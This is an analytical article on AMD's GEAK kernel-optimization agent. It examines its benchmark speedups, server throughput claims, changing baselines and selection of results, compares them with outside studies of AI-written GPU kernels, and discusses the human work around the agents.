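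### Why version 4 seems to score lower than version 3

In the main tests of versions 3 and 4, GEAK starts from a working kernel and tries to make it faster. This table combines AMD's published results for version 3 with those in its version 4 announcement.

| Version | Kernels | GPU | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 HIP | MI355X | 3.02x |
| 3 | 17 Triton | MI355X | 2.22x |
| 3 | 12 FlyDSL | MI355X | 1.06x |
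| 3.2 | 16 HIP | MI300X class | 1.99x |
| 3.2 | 15 Triton | MI300X class | 1.64x |
| 4 | 16 HIP | MI300X class | 2.72x |
| 4 | 15 Triton | MI300X class | 2.21x |

GEAK's headline HIP speedup fell from 3.02x to 2.72x, while its Triton speedup stayed flat. AMD doesn't explain the difference, but the change of GPU is the most likely cause. A speedup depends on how badly the original kernel suits the chip, and a kernel that wastes most of an MI355X's capacity may waste less of an MI300X's. The Triton test sets also differ in size. AMD ran the version 4 tests with "single-stream parallelism", which may have given the agents fewer simultaneous attempts than in the version 3 tests. Version 3.2 may also have been worse than version 3, though that seems less likely.

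The useful comparison is between versions 3.2 and 4, because AMD reports results for both on the same number of kernels and the same class of GPU. Version 4's kernels were about 1.35x as fast as version 3.2's on Triton and 1.37x as fast on HIP, based on the ratio of their scores.

An earlier upgrade shows that a high average speedup can carry over poorly to other kernels. AMD reported an average speedup of 3.32x for version 2 in that version's own tests, but on four Triton kernels that versions 2 and 3 could both handle, version 2's speedup was only 1.03x. AMD gives version 3's average on those four as 1.95x, although the four ratios it lists average 1.87x. Much of that average comes from one kernel with a 3.95x speedup.

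### Better workflow or better language model?

AMD credits version 4's improvement to specialist agents, independent verification and learning from round to round, "rather than from simply using a larger model". Checking this would require running versions 3.2 and 4 with the same language model. AMD says its version 4 evaluation used Claude Opus 4.8 unless otherwise specified, but it doesn't name the model it used for version 3.2. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), AMD's benchmark for coding agents, ran version 3 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

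The announcement does not make clear whether version 3.2 used Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. If it also used Opus 4.6, the newer model could account for some or all of the gain. AMD's explanation is reasonable if the general statement about Opus 4.8 covers both versions.

In 2025, AMD tested the effect of version 1's workflow separately from the model's by using GPT-4.1 throughout and adding one component at a time. Direct prompting produced correct kernels for 8.7% of the 184 tasks. Adding notes on the hardware and on efficient Triton code raised that to 20.1%, adding a similar kernel as an example raised it to 27.2%, and adding the Optimizer raised it to 40.8%. The average speedup of the correct kernels rose from 0.52x to 1.45x. These results show that a workflow can matter a great deal when the model stays the same, at least with a 2025 model. AMD has published no comparable test of version 4.

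The best evidence for version 4's workflow is a test on head kernels. Claude Code alone achieved a geometric mean speedup of 1.09x, while GEAK, which runs inside Claude Code, achieved 1.33x. Both presumably used Opus 4.8, in which case the difference comes from what GEAK adds, including time. The 1.33x score matches runs that averaged 70 minutes, but AMD doesn't say how long Claude Code worked. A coding agent told to keep trying for 70 minutes might close part of the gap.

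GEAK's score on head kernels rose with longer runs:

| Average time | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|
| 47 minutes | 1.300x |
| 70 minutes | 1.328x |
| 104 minutes | 1.511x |

AMD describes this as clear scaling, but three points are weak evidence for that. The first 23 extra minutes made the kernels only 2% faster, and the next 34 made them 14% faster. This pattern is odd because a search usually has diminishing returns. Perhaps the longer runs had time for the deep-explore engineer's broader rewrites, or GEAK got lucky on a few kernels. AMD doesn't report the number of kernels or the spread between repeated runs, which would help distinguish these explanations.

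These differences would matter in a server. By Amdahl's law, if a kernel takes 60% of the running time, a 1.09x speedup raises throughput by 5%, a 1.33x speedup by 17% and a 1.511x speedup by 25%. A typical 1.33x speedup would produce the reported 21.8% gain only if the dense linear kernel took about 72% of the running time. With a 1.511x speedup, the kernel would need to take 53%. So either that kernel took up most of its server's running time or GEAK sped it up more than usual.

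### Throughput gains on five models

AMD also reports how version 4 changed the throughput of whole servers. All the runs used 64 concurrent requests with 1K input and 1K output tokens, except the one that showed a 42.2% gain on MiniMax-M3. TileLang, which appears in two rows, is another Python-based kernel language. The column on the origin of the new code is inferred, because AMD lists only the languages.

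| Model | GPU and server | Kernel | Change | Likely origin of the new code | Throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, FP8 | MI300X, SGLang | Dense GEMM | Triton to CK | Existing library code | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, FP8 | MI300X, SGLang | Dense GEMM | Triton to FlyDSL | Unclear, perhaps new | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6, INT4 | MI300, SGLang | Mixture-of-experts | Triton to Triton | Revision of the original | 25.4% |
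| DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4 | MI355X, vLLM | Attention | TileLang to TileLang | Revision of the original | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4 | MI355X, vLLM | Attention | TileLang to Triton | New, perhaps from an earlier GEAK run | 108% |

The case that GEAK used existing library code is strongest for Qwen3.5-27B. GEAK doesn't write new head kernels in CK by default, so it most likely found that an existing CK kernel was faster and switched the server to it. The origin of the FlyDSL kernel for Qwen3-14B is less clear. GEAK can write in FlyDSL, but engineers had also contributed FlyDSL code to SGLang by May 2026, so an existing kernel may have been available.

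When the language stayed the same, as with Kimi, GEAK probably edited the existing kernel. Switching from TileLang to Triton on DeepSeek V4 Pro required a different kernel, but version 3 of GEAK had already written a Triton kernel for that model's attention, and version 4 may have started from it. AMD also doesn't say whether the 108% gain is measured against the original TileLang kernel or the improved one. The original is more likely, because otherwise the two gains would compound to about 3.1x and AMD would have had a larger number to advertise.

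The two Qwen gains come from replacing the same slow Triton kernel, which SGLang was using on the MI300X for GEMMs with 8-bit weights and one scale per block. They are therefore closer to one discovery than two. Anyone serving another model through that kernel might get a similar gain by switching kernels, without running GEAK.

All but one of the gains in the table are also larger than GEAK's usual 1.33x kernel speedup could produce. That speedup would raise throughput by only 33%, even if the kernel took all of a server's running time. The 96% gain on Qwen3-14B requires a kernel at least 1.96x faster, or faster still if the server spent any time on other work. AMD describes the kernels in the head-kernel test as already tuned, but the kernels behind these serving gains probably weren't, or at least not for these models and GPUs.

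Some of the listed configurations must be wrong or incomplete. AMD marks every run in the table as TP1, meaning a single GPU. One GPU can hold the Qwen models, but Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6, has a trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. If K2.6 is the same size, its weights take about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while an MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 800 gigabytes on a GPU that has 288. AMD may have copied the label from the rows above or tested cut-down versions of the models, so it isn't clear which setup produced these gains.

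AMD gives only percentages for these runs, not tokens per second before and after, so it is hard to tell whether a server started out slow by the standards of the time. The Qwen results would be the easiest for an outsider to check, since each needs only one MI300X.

### DeepSeek V4's attention and its changing baseline

AMD published more detail about version 3's work on DeepSeek V4, including tokens per second. The model uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing keys and values in compressed form. Its attention is also sparse, so the kernel has to collect selected entries from the KV cache before calculating attention.

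AMD had GEAK translate a PyTorch reference into two Triton kernels. The decode kernel went from 0.66x the reference's speed to 4.94x. AMD tested the prefill kernel on two groups of settings, which differ in the number of attention heads and selected tokens. GEAK's first version roughly matched PyTorch on the lighter group and reached 0.67x on the heavier one. GEAK then moved the gathering of cached data into the kernel and searched for better tile sizes, which raised the speedups to 6.85x and 4.75x. A newer release of Triton, a wider search over settings and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit sums raised them to 9.13x and 6.92x. The kernels passed 304 existing tests for prefill and 4,748 for decode.

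The PyTorch reference, which came from a test suite, was a very weak baseline. In *amd/deepseek_v4 integration 4/N*, the SGLang contributor 1am9trash (2026) notes that a PyTorch version of this attention in SGLang launched 101 kernels per call, while a TileLang version launched two. Each launch takes time, and most of the 101 kernels would write an intermediate result to main memory for the next one to read back. Almost any competent kernel that combined these steps would be several times faster.

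The serving test used a better baseline. AMD put GEAK's kernels into SGLang in place of the TileLang kernel and served the model on eight MI355X GPUs, with 8K tokens in and 1K out. Throughput rose by between 16% and 110%, with larger gains at higher concurrency. AMD gives full results for 32 concurrent requests:

| | TileLang kernel | GEAK's Triton kernels | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, tokens per second | 3,002 | 6,293 | 2.10x |
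| Time to first token | 34.6 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 3.71x |
| Gap between tokens | 32.2 milliseconds | 28.6 milliseconds | 1.12x |

The throughput figures must include prompt tokens, since 32 users who each receive a token every 32 milliseconds get only about 1,000 tokens a second in total. The 2.10x ratio is still meaningful because both runs have the same mix of prompt and output tokens.

Most of the improvement came from prefill. A user waited 25.3 seconds less for the first token. Over the remaining 1,023 tokens of a 1K reply, shorter gaps between tokens saved only another 3.6 seconds. The decode kernel that had shown a 4.94x speedup over PyTorch made little difference, either because the TileLang kernel was already reasonably good at decode or because other work took up most of each step. Accuracy on GSM8K went from 0.936 to 0.942, which is within normal variation.

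A wait of 35 seconds for the first token suggests that the original server was far from finished, and outside measurements support this. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) tracked its speed on the same GPU and server, also with 8K in, 1K out and 32 concurrent requests. Multiplying the published per-GPU figures by eight makes them comparable with AMD's:

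| Measurement | Tokens per second on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 4 May | 2,594 |
| AMD, TileLang kernel | 3,002 |
| SemiAnalysis, 10 May | 3,906 |
| AMD, GEAK's Triton kernels | 6,293 |
| SemiAnalysis, 21 May | 6,494 |

AMD's starting point looks like the public software of early May, and its result is slightly below what the public software achieved on 21 May. SemiAnalysis attributes the public gains to 31 code changes by named engineers and doesn't mention GEAK. One of those changes, dated 11 May, is a Triton kernel for the same sparse attention.

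An AMD engineer may have used GEAK to write that kernel, in which case GEAK also contributed to the public gains. If not, human engineers removed the same bottleneck at about the same time. The pull request that AMD cites for GEAK's kernels has a higher number than one dated 22 May, so AMD probably submitted those kernels after the public version had reached 6,494 tokens per second. Someone already running that version would have had much less to gain than 2.10x.

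The measurement is still valid, since GEAK's kernels did double the throughput of a real server. But the model was less than a month old. At that stage, anyone who fixed the attention kernel could have doubled throughput, and a baseline could go out of date within two weeks.

The 108% gain in the version 4 table is close to the 110% here, and both came from replacing TileLang with Triton. The listed setups differ in almost everything else, including the server, number of GPUs, request lengths and concurrency, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

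### What the 3.3x and 2.4x averages measure

AMD's largest claims are for ROCm.AI as a whole. In July, AMD said that AI-driven optimization of kernels, memory management and scheduling improved inference by an average of 3.3x and training by an average of 2.4x over ROCm 7 on the same hardware. That wording makes it easy to credit AMD's agents with the entire gain.

AMD's footnotes describe a broader comparison. For inference, AMD compared ROCm 7.0 with a preview based on ROCm 7.2.2, running GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on eight MI355X GPUs. It also changed the serving software, as noted earlier for GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. For DeepSeek-R1, the package names suggest a move from a September 2025 version to a June 2026 one, so the result also includes nine months of ordinary work by SGLang's contributors.

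The training figure has even less to do with GEAK. AMD trained three other models (DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3-16B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) using Megatron-LM software. GEAK's end-to-end program works on SGLang and vLLM servers, not on training runs. GEAK could have improved individual kernels that training uses, but AMD doesn't mention this in the footnotes.

Agents probably contributed to the inference figure. *AMD's Agentic Optimization Loop*, a post by TensorWave, which rents out AMD GPUs, describes an AMD agent that raised GLM-5's throughput by 193% over a baseline from February and March. AMD's own baseline for GLM-5 is a package dated 19 February, so the two gains may overlap a good deal. The agent found that AMD's software had no tuned settings for many of GLM-5's matrix shapes, and it tuned 55 GEMM kernels. This work was valuable, but much of it was filling in missing settings.

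The 3.3x also depends on how AMD averaged its results. AMD describes it as a "combined average" of tokens per second across the three models and doesn't give a result for each. If AMD added up the tokens before dividing, the fastest model would affect the result most. Suppose two models each go from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second and a third goes from 4,000 to 16,000. The individual speedups are 2x, 2x and 4x, which average 2.7x, but the total goes from 6,000 to 20,000, or 3.3x. AMD's real numbers may be very different. The footnotes also omit the request lengths and the concurrency.

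AMD's longer technical article on ROCm 10 doesn't break the averages down either. To isolate GEAK's share, AMD would have to keep ROCm and the server fixed, run Hyperloom with and without its kernel phase, and give both runs the same amount of time. Until someone does that, 3.3x is best read as the benefit of updating AMD's whole software stack, and users who have already updated shouldn't expect the same gain from Hyperloom.

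### Which results AMD publishes

AMD's serving results for version 4 include no failures, but Hyperloom treats "no_gain" as a normal outcome, so some runs presumably end that way. AMD doesn't say how many models it tried before choosing five for the table. If it tried many more, the table may show GEAK's best results rather than its typical ones. AMD cautions that its figures apply to particular workloads and don't guarantee similar gains elsewhere.

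Choosing these results from a longer list makes the table a poor basis for predicting the gain on another model, particularly one whose kernels engineers have already tuned. The gains on that server are still real, since a 96% improvement is far too large to be noise.

AMD's kernel tests are less open to this problem because they report an average over a set of kernels, including those where GEAK achieved little. AMD also published several unflattering averages that it could have left out. Version 3 gained only 6% on 12 FlyDSL kernels. It gained 14% on the four HIP kernels that required changes across a whole code repository, compared with speedups of more than 4x on simpler HIP tasks. Younesian and colleagues, who work at AMD, complain that most public evidence on kernel agents is "a cherry-picked demo on a single kernel".

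AMD has published one serving gain that probably started from a well-tuned baseline. It used GEAK version 3 to improve an attention kernel for its entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which chip makers compete for the best score. The gain was 8–10% on the model GPT-OSS 120B. Engineers preparing an MLPerf entry have a strong incentive to fix obvious problems first, so this result may be a better guide to what GEAK adds after experts have tuned a system. One example can't establish a typical figure, but the contrast with gains of 60% and 96% fits the view that GEAK's largest gains come from servers with a poorly chosen kernel.

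The 21.8% result lies between the MLPerf gain and the smallest gain in AMD's serving results, so its size is unremarkable for GEAK. That makes it easier to believe, but it may have been selected in the same way as those results. Shan and colleagues quoted it from notes that record successes, and they mention only one disappointment, the grouped GEMM. AMD also selected the example reports in GEAK's code repository. A complete list of the models on which AMD ran version 4, including those with no gain, would be more informative than another report of a large gain.

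## What evidence from outside GEAK adds

To raise a server's throughput by about 20%, GEAK has to make some kernel much faster, and that kernel has to take up a large part of the running time. Many published tests measure how much faster agents can make a kernel, but few measure how much of the running time those kernels take up. Most of the publishers also have a stake in the results, because they sell GPUs, buy them in bulk or build their own agents.

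### AMD's common test for several agents

AgentKernelArena, AMD's open-source benchmark, tests different coding agents on the same kernels. Of its 214 tasks, 148 involve speeding up a Triton kernel, 36 speeding up a HIP kernel, 26 converting PyTorch code to HIP, and four editing kernels inside a full code repository. A separate program compiles the result, tests it on every listed shape and measures its speed, so the agent never times its own work.

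A kernel earns 20 points for compiling, 100 for correct output and 100 times its speedup, so a correct kernel that runs 1.5x as fast scores 270. Because the speedup term has no cap, one very large speedup can outweigh many good results.

Younesian and colleagues ran six combinations of agent and language model on 44 of the tasks, using an MI300X. Each agent had an hour per task and instructions to try up to three versions. GEAK version 3 had the highest average speedup in every category. Claude Code with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, is the most useful comparison:

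| Tasks | GEAK 3, average | GEAK 3, median | Claude Code, average | Claude Code, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 HIP kernels | 9.04x | 3.03x | 6.08x | 3.05x |
| 20 Triton kernels | 2.75x | 1.31x | 1.95x | 1.04x |
| 4 kernels in rocPRIM, an AMD library | 1.20x | 1.17x | 1.15x | 1.11x |

On HIP kernels, the median speedups are practically equal. GEAK's higher average comes from a few very large speedups, which suggests some of the original kernels were very slow.

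The Triton median is a better guide to serving performance because half of those tasks come from vLLM. It is 1.31x, close to version 4's 1.33x on head kernels, so a typical speedup would again fall short of the 21.8% gain unless one kernel took most of the running time. But a quarter of GEAK's Triton kernels became at least about 2x faster, and a kernel with a 2x speedup would produce that gain if it took around 35% of the running time.

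AMD's authorship matters because the company chose the 44 tasks, wrote the notes on the MI300X that every agent receives, and entered its own agent. Half of the Triton tasks come from ROCmBench, an AMD test set that GEAK's developers may have had in mind while building the agent. GEAK also runs several sub-agents in parallel, so it can do more work in an hour than a single agent. Younesian and colleagues are open about most of this. They call the comparison one data point and say that firmer conclusions would need more tasks and repeated runs. The code is public, so anyone with an MI300X can add tasks and repeat the runs.

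### Different models in the same loop

A second AMD project helps separate the effect of the agent from that of the language model inside it. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 62,153 HIP samples and 39,893 Triton kernels that had compiled and passed tests on AMD GPUs, and used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then ran the trained model and three commercial models in the same loop, taken from GEAK version 2, with up to three rounds per task.

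On 184 Triton tasks, the share of correct kernels depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Correct after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 33.2% |

These results weaken AMD's case that GEAK version 4 improved because of its workflow, since changing only the model can make a large difference. But the table measures correctness, and the commercial models in it are old. In AgentKernelArena, newer models produced correct kernels almost every time, which left much less room for a better model to improve correctness.

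Speed was harder to teach than correctness. When the models had one attempt at improving existing HIP kernels, the trained Qwen3-8B produced correct code for 84% of them, close to GPT-5's 87%. Its ten best correct kernels were only 1.14x faster on average, compared with 1.32x for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training data but did not check it for kernels that do nearly the same thing in different code, so some of the gain in correctness may come from familiarity with similar kernels.

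### Against kernels already in production

Alibaba's Atrex study uses tasks closer to what a model server runs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, recorded the kernels running on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and reduced them to 30 operations in 440 shapes. The study scores each operation by the fraction of the hardware's roofline that its kernel reaches, or zero if there is no correct kernel, and weights it by its share of GPU time. It calls the test chip "XPU-A", but the profiler and the production kernels suggest it is an AMD GPU.

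Six frontier models had to write the kernels in FlyDSL, AMD's newer and less familiar language. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.7% of the roofline. No model beat the production kernels on the median operation. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, at 0.99x their speed, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.85x and the other four at 0.33x or less. Some models passed the correctness test by calling PyTorch or an existing library and writing little FlyDSL.

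Yang and colleagues got better results when they gave two of the models a workflow much like GEAK's, with hardware profiling, reference kernels, written optimization advice and repeated rounds. On the three operations they tried, Opus 4.7's kernels went from 0.78x, 0.71x and 0.04x of production speed to 1.17x, 1.27x and 1.31x. Qwen3.7-Max's kernels also beat production on all three, by 6% to 20%.

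This is good evidence from outside AMD that such a workflow can beat kernels in commercial use. But Alibaba was testing its own agent, and the test was small, with one shape per operation and one timed run of each. The production attention kernel, at least, was also a fairly easy target. It reached only about 36% of the roofline because the model's dimensions fit the chip's matrix instructions badly.

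The Atrex traces also give a rare estimate of how much time such kernels take. The kernel most similar to the MXFP8 dense linear kernel is an 8-bit matrix multiplication with block scales, which accounts for 8.5% of the weighted GPU time. On a server with that share, an infinitely fast replacement would raise throughput by only 9.3%. But 8.5% is an average over many models, including some that don't use the kernel. The reported gain requires a share of 18% or more, which is above average, but an agent that picks its targets from a profile should find its best results on servers with above-average shares.

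Decode also suits a kernel-writing agent. SemiAnalysis described the 21.8% gain as decode-bound, and a dense layer in decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth. In the Atrex test, Opus 4.7's median score was 20.7% of the roofline on operations limited by memory bandwidth and 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic.

Results elsewhere are mixed on whether agents beat production code. On Nvidia's B200, *FastKernels* (2026) found that kernels from four agents averaged 1.6x to 6.6x the speed of production kernels, counting only the operations the agents got right. *Ave* (2026) tested another agent against expert-optimized kernels, including those in AMD's own GEMM library. With a GPT model, the agent's kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts layers ran at 0.89x to 0.99x the speed of the experts' versions. Agents deployed for this work often spend hours on each kernel,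 whereas the basic Atrex test used a single prompt.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the different baselines. A production kernel may handle hundreds of shapes and perform only moderately well on many of them, while an expert reference is often close to the best anyone has achieved. A large speedup is therefore much more plausible where nobody had tuned the old kernel for the shapes in question.

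*FastKernels* also gives a reason to test every replacement in the full model. Of 71 larger modules in which an agent had outperformed the production code, 26 gave wrong results once the smaller kernels inside them were also agent-written. GEAK checks the server's output to catch this kind of failure.

### From a faster kernel to a faster model

The closest outside parallel to the 21.8% gain comes from Meta. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote an attention kernel for the MI350X, an air-cooled counterpart of the MI355X. The kernel's running time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the model's training throughput rose by 25%. If nothing else changed, the kernel took up about 36% of the model's training time before the rewrite, which is well within the range of shares that would explain GEAK's figure.

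The old kernel took twice as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200. Many of its threads added their results to the same memory locations, which is slow on a GPU made of eight separate dies. The agent recognized the pattern from a library of tuning advice that Meta's engineers had prepared. It rewrote the kernel to collect the sums in registers and write them once, which made the MI350X 15–20% faster than the B200 on this operation.

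Meta used the same workflow on dozens of other production kernels and reports a success rate above 80%, though it doesn't define success or give the gain for each model. Meta chose the 25% example, which comes from training a recommendation model rather than serving a language model. Some of the paper's contributors work at AMD, and Meta wants AMD's chips to succeed so that it depends less on Nvidia. But Meta trains on tens of thousands of these GPUs, so a false speedup would hurt Meta itself.

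A study of Nvidia's A100 suggests a much smaller gain than 21.8%. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 standard operations and confirmed a speedup on 22 of them, with a median of 1.235x. They then profiled real models to see where such kernels could help. When the transformers in the study generated text, 80–86% of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that they classed as already optimal. Another 9–17% went to operations where an agent might help, and the projected gain for the whole model was roughly 1% to 2.5%.

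That projection, which would make GEAK's 21.8% look absurd, assumes that no agent can improve the matrix multiplication kernels, and GEAK reportedly rewrote one. The assumption is reasonable for Nvidia's library on a GPU from 2020 but weaker for AMD. Zhang and colleagues list matrix multiplication as an area where the MI350X still needs work, partly because AMD's library handles irregular shapes less well than Nvidia's. AMD's own Qwen results, in which a different GEMM kernel raised throughput by 60% and 96%, are consistent with this.

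Such gaps can sometimes be closed without an agent. Meta and AMD also developed Origami, a set of formulas that predicts the best block sizes for a matrix multiplication from the chip's cache sizes, bandwidth and arithmetic speed. The prediction takes microseconds, and the block sizes it picks reach 93% of the performance of those found by exhaustive search. GEAK would have less to improve on a server that already chose its matrix multiplication settings this well.

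### Getting a model to run and making it fast

Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview concerns an earlier stage of the work. Anthropic says the model ported or wrote almost all the kernels the company needed for the MI355X in about three days. Co-founder Tom Brown said in a video for investors on 10 November 2026 that this took "basically no human intervention". According to a footnote on the slide, the claim covers only prompt processing for one model. Anthropic compares the three days with six to 12 months, but it estimated that figure from its experience with earlier chips, and no team did the same job by hand.

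The prospectus for the share sale is more cautious, crediting Anthropic's engineering teams, "leveraging Claude", and giving no number of days. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic hasn't said whether the three days included decode or how the model's speed compared with its speed on Nvidia's GPUs.

Anthropic had reasons to make the port sound impressive, since it sells Claude and was about to sell shares. It has also agreed to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD hardware, and AMD was among the companies buying Anthropic's stock at the offering. But because Anthropic buys GPUs, it has less reason than AMD to exaggerate what AMD's chips can do.

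Bringing up a model on a new chip is a different task from speeding up a tuned server. There may be no AMD kernel to improve on, and the goal is to get correct answers at an acceptable speed. That speed can be far below what the chip allows, as the later threefold improvement of MiniMax-M3 in vLLM shows.

Anthropic's account, if accurate, makes it easy to believe that an agent can write a working MXFP8 kernel for the MI355X without an engineer's help. GEAK version 4 also runs on Claude models, which makes the comparison more relevant. But a useful first version could be slower than the kernel GEAK had to improve on, so the three-day port is weak evidence about the size of GEAK's gain.

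### How quickly the baseline moved

Through ordinary optimization, vLLM raised the MXFP8 throughput of MiniMax-M3, a model that GEAK also worked on, from 297.8 to 623.7 tokens per second per GPU, or 2.09x. The measurements used four MI355X GPUs at a concurrency of 128. The account of this work doesn't mention GEAK, although some of the engineers work at AMD and could have used it.

The total came from many separate changes. One set matched block sizes to each GPU's actual slice of the matrices and reordered the mixture-of-experts work so that neighbouring pieces could share cached data. It made the server 1.08x to 1.46x as fast in four-GPU tests, with the largest gains at low concurrency. Another change, a sparse attention kernel from AMD's AITER library, added 5.6% in MXFP8. Compared with these gains, 21.8% from one change would be large but not extraordinary.

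The same account shows that a later version of vLLM had surpassed GEAK's MiniMax-M3 result by September. After GEAK's changes, eight GPUs serving 64 requests produced 1,683 tokens per second. The later vLLM version produced 342.4 tokens per second per GPU on four GPUs serving 32 requests. Two such servers would match GEAK's eight GPUs and 64 requests and produce about 2,739 tokens per second, 63% more than GEAK's optimized server. Both tests used MXFP8, 8K prompts and 1K replies. Some of the advantage may come from splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight, which reduces communication.

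GEAK's two kernel changes might still help the newer server. Their effect would depend on what the other engineers had improved in the meantime. In this invented example, a kernel takes 30 of a server's 100 units of running time, and an agent's version takes 12:

| What others improve first | Time with the old kernel | Time with the agent's kernel | Throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 82 | 22% |
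| The same kernel, from 30 to 15 | 85 | 82 | 4% |
| Everything else, from 70 to 35 | 65 | 47 | 38% |

An old gain shrinks when other engineers fix the same bottleneck, and it can grow when they fix a different one. The dense layers of MiniMax-M3 are an example of the first case. By 8 July, AMD had added an option to ATOM, its model server, that converts the model's attention and dense layers to a different 8-bit format as they load. According to AMD's *Scaling MiniMax-M3 Inference with Distributed Serving and Operator Co-Design*, this also works for the version of the model released in MXFP8. The converted layers no longer use an MXFP8 kernel, so a faster one would add nothing. No one has said that the 21.8% gain came from MiniMax-M3, but by the time the figure reached the press, any gain on those layers would already have been irrelevant to ATOM users with this option.

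Results from MLPerf Inference v6.1, the September 2026 round of the industry benchmark, suggest that software gains of this size are common even on Nvidia's mature platform. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software optimizations improved Nvidia's performance by up to 1.6x over v6.0. Although this is the best case from a company with many engineers and a strong incentive to win, the 60% gain is almost three times the 21.8% reported for GEAK.

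The HardverFokusz.hu report doesn't mention GEAK. Neither does AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* in its summary of the company's guide to its v6.1 entries. The MLPerf gain that AMD credits to GEAK is the earlier 8–10% on GPT-OSS 120B. For v6.1, AMD published the software images, model weights and instructions that outsiders need to repeat its measurements. A similar package for the 21.8% run would let them check that result too.

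## What people still do and what limits the agents

The news report that described the 21.8% gain as independently confirmed also said that no human engineer had worked on the kernels. That may be true of the run, since GEAK can write and test a kernel unattended. But people built the system, and people are still responsible for any code that goes into public software.

### What GEAK does alone

AMD's *Hyperloom documentation* (2026) says the system analyzes a workload, changes it and validates the result "all without requiring manual intervention". The user supplies a model and a load, and the agents do the rest. According to ITPro, Vamsi Boppana of AMD said a lead developer had put 14,000 models through Hyperloom, which he said would previously have been impossible to imagine, even for a large team. Without a success rate, it's unclear how many of those models became faster.

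For the DeepSeek V4 attention kernel, AMD's team chose the baseline and the correctness tests, and decided against redesigning the algorithm. GEAK wrote and tuned the kernels. The result then went to SGLang as a public pull request for the project's maintainers to review. AMD also writes that profiling "helped us avoid several misleading optimization directions", so engineers may have steered the search at times.

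### The work around a run

Most of the human work comes before or after a run. People build the harness and write the expert skills. AMD's engineers and open-source contributors maintain the libraries that supply GEAK's candidate kernels, along with the serving software that provides its baselines.

Fixing a mistake in that software can raise throughput by far more than 21.8%. SemiAnalysis reports that in March 2026, one change to how vLLM selected an attention kernel from AMD's AITER library raised Kimi K2.5's speed on the MI355X from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens per second per user. Peak throughput rose 7.7x. An agent that started from the faulty version could have reported a very large gain just by restoring the right kernel.

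Little of this work is on record for the 21.8% result:

| Work | Who normally does it | What is known for the 21.8% run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and timing the kernel | GEAK's agents | The gain came from a rewrite recorded in GEAK's notes, with no account of who did what |
| Building the harness | AMD's developers | AMD built and repaired GEAK's harness, but the version used is unknown |
| Writing expert skills | Human experts | Off by default, with no record of whether anyone turned them on |
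| Maintaining libraries and baselines | AMD and open-source contributors | The original kernel is unidentified |
| Choosing the model and load | The user, or a program the user sets up | Unknown |
| Reviewing and maintaining the patch | Engineers and project maintainers | No public patch has been linked to the result |

The run behind the reported 21.8% throughput gain was plausibly done "without human kernel engineers", but this is undocumented, and the description is wrong for GEAK as a whole. AMD's developers also use AI for much of the surrounding work. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD is using Claude to speed up ROCm development, so the harness and libraries may also contain a good deal of AI-written code.

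### Reviewing and maintaining the code

A user can keep a GEAK kernel as a private overlay, but releasing it to others takes more work. AMD describes GEAK's output as "reviewable patches", and IT-Online's *AMD ROCm 10 adds AI-native developer experience* (2026) says Hyperloom's reports contain proposed code changes, which leaves a developer to decide whether to accept them.

Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, expects agents to do much of the reviewing too. LinearB reports that in his approach, which he calls "intent-to-outcome orchestration", people define the end state and the success criteria, and accept code they may not be able to follow without an agent's help. Elangovan has an agent take apart a 100,000-line program instead of reading it line by line. This saves a lot of time but makes the success criteria more important. If the criteria are 200 short mathematics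 questions and a throughput test, a reviewer who relies on them will miss the same faults GEAK missed.

A kernel still needs maintenance after it is accepted. According to vLLM (2026), the project merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day, and its automated tests used 13 million minutes of machine time, about 113 hours per merged change. A change that works on Nvidia's H100 may fail to compile on AMD hardware or slightly alter a model's output there. A new kernel can break in the same way when the code around it changes, and someone then has to notice and repair it.

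### Why agents need so many GPUs

Every version of a kernel has to run on a real GPU before anyone knows whether it is fast. GEAK's agents take turns on each GPU, so adding agents can produce more code, but the same hardware can't test it all at once.

Shan and colleagues say that an AMD engineer working on multi-machine serving used to need a couple of machines. Now one engineer can run dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs and may start its own sub-agents. AMD was bringing 2,000 more MI355X GPUs online in July 2026 and planned to add 6,000 MI325X and MI355X GPUs later that year. Shan and colleagues expected the total still to be less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development.

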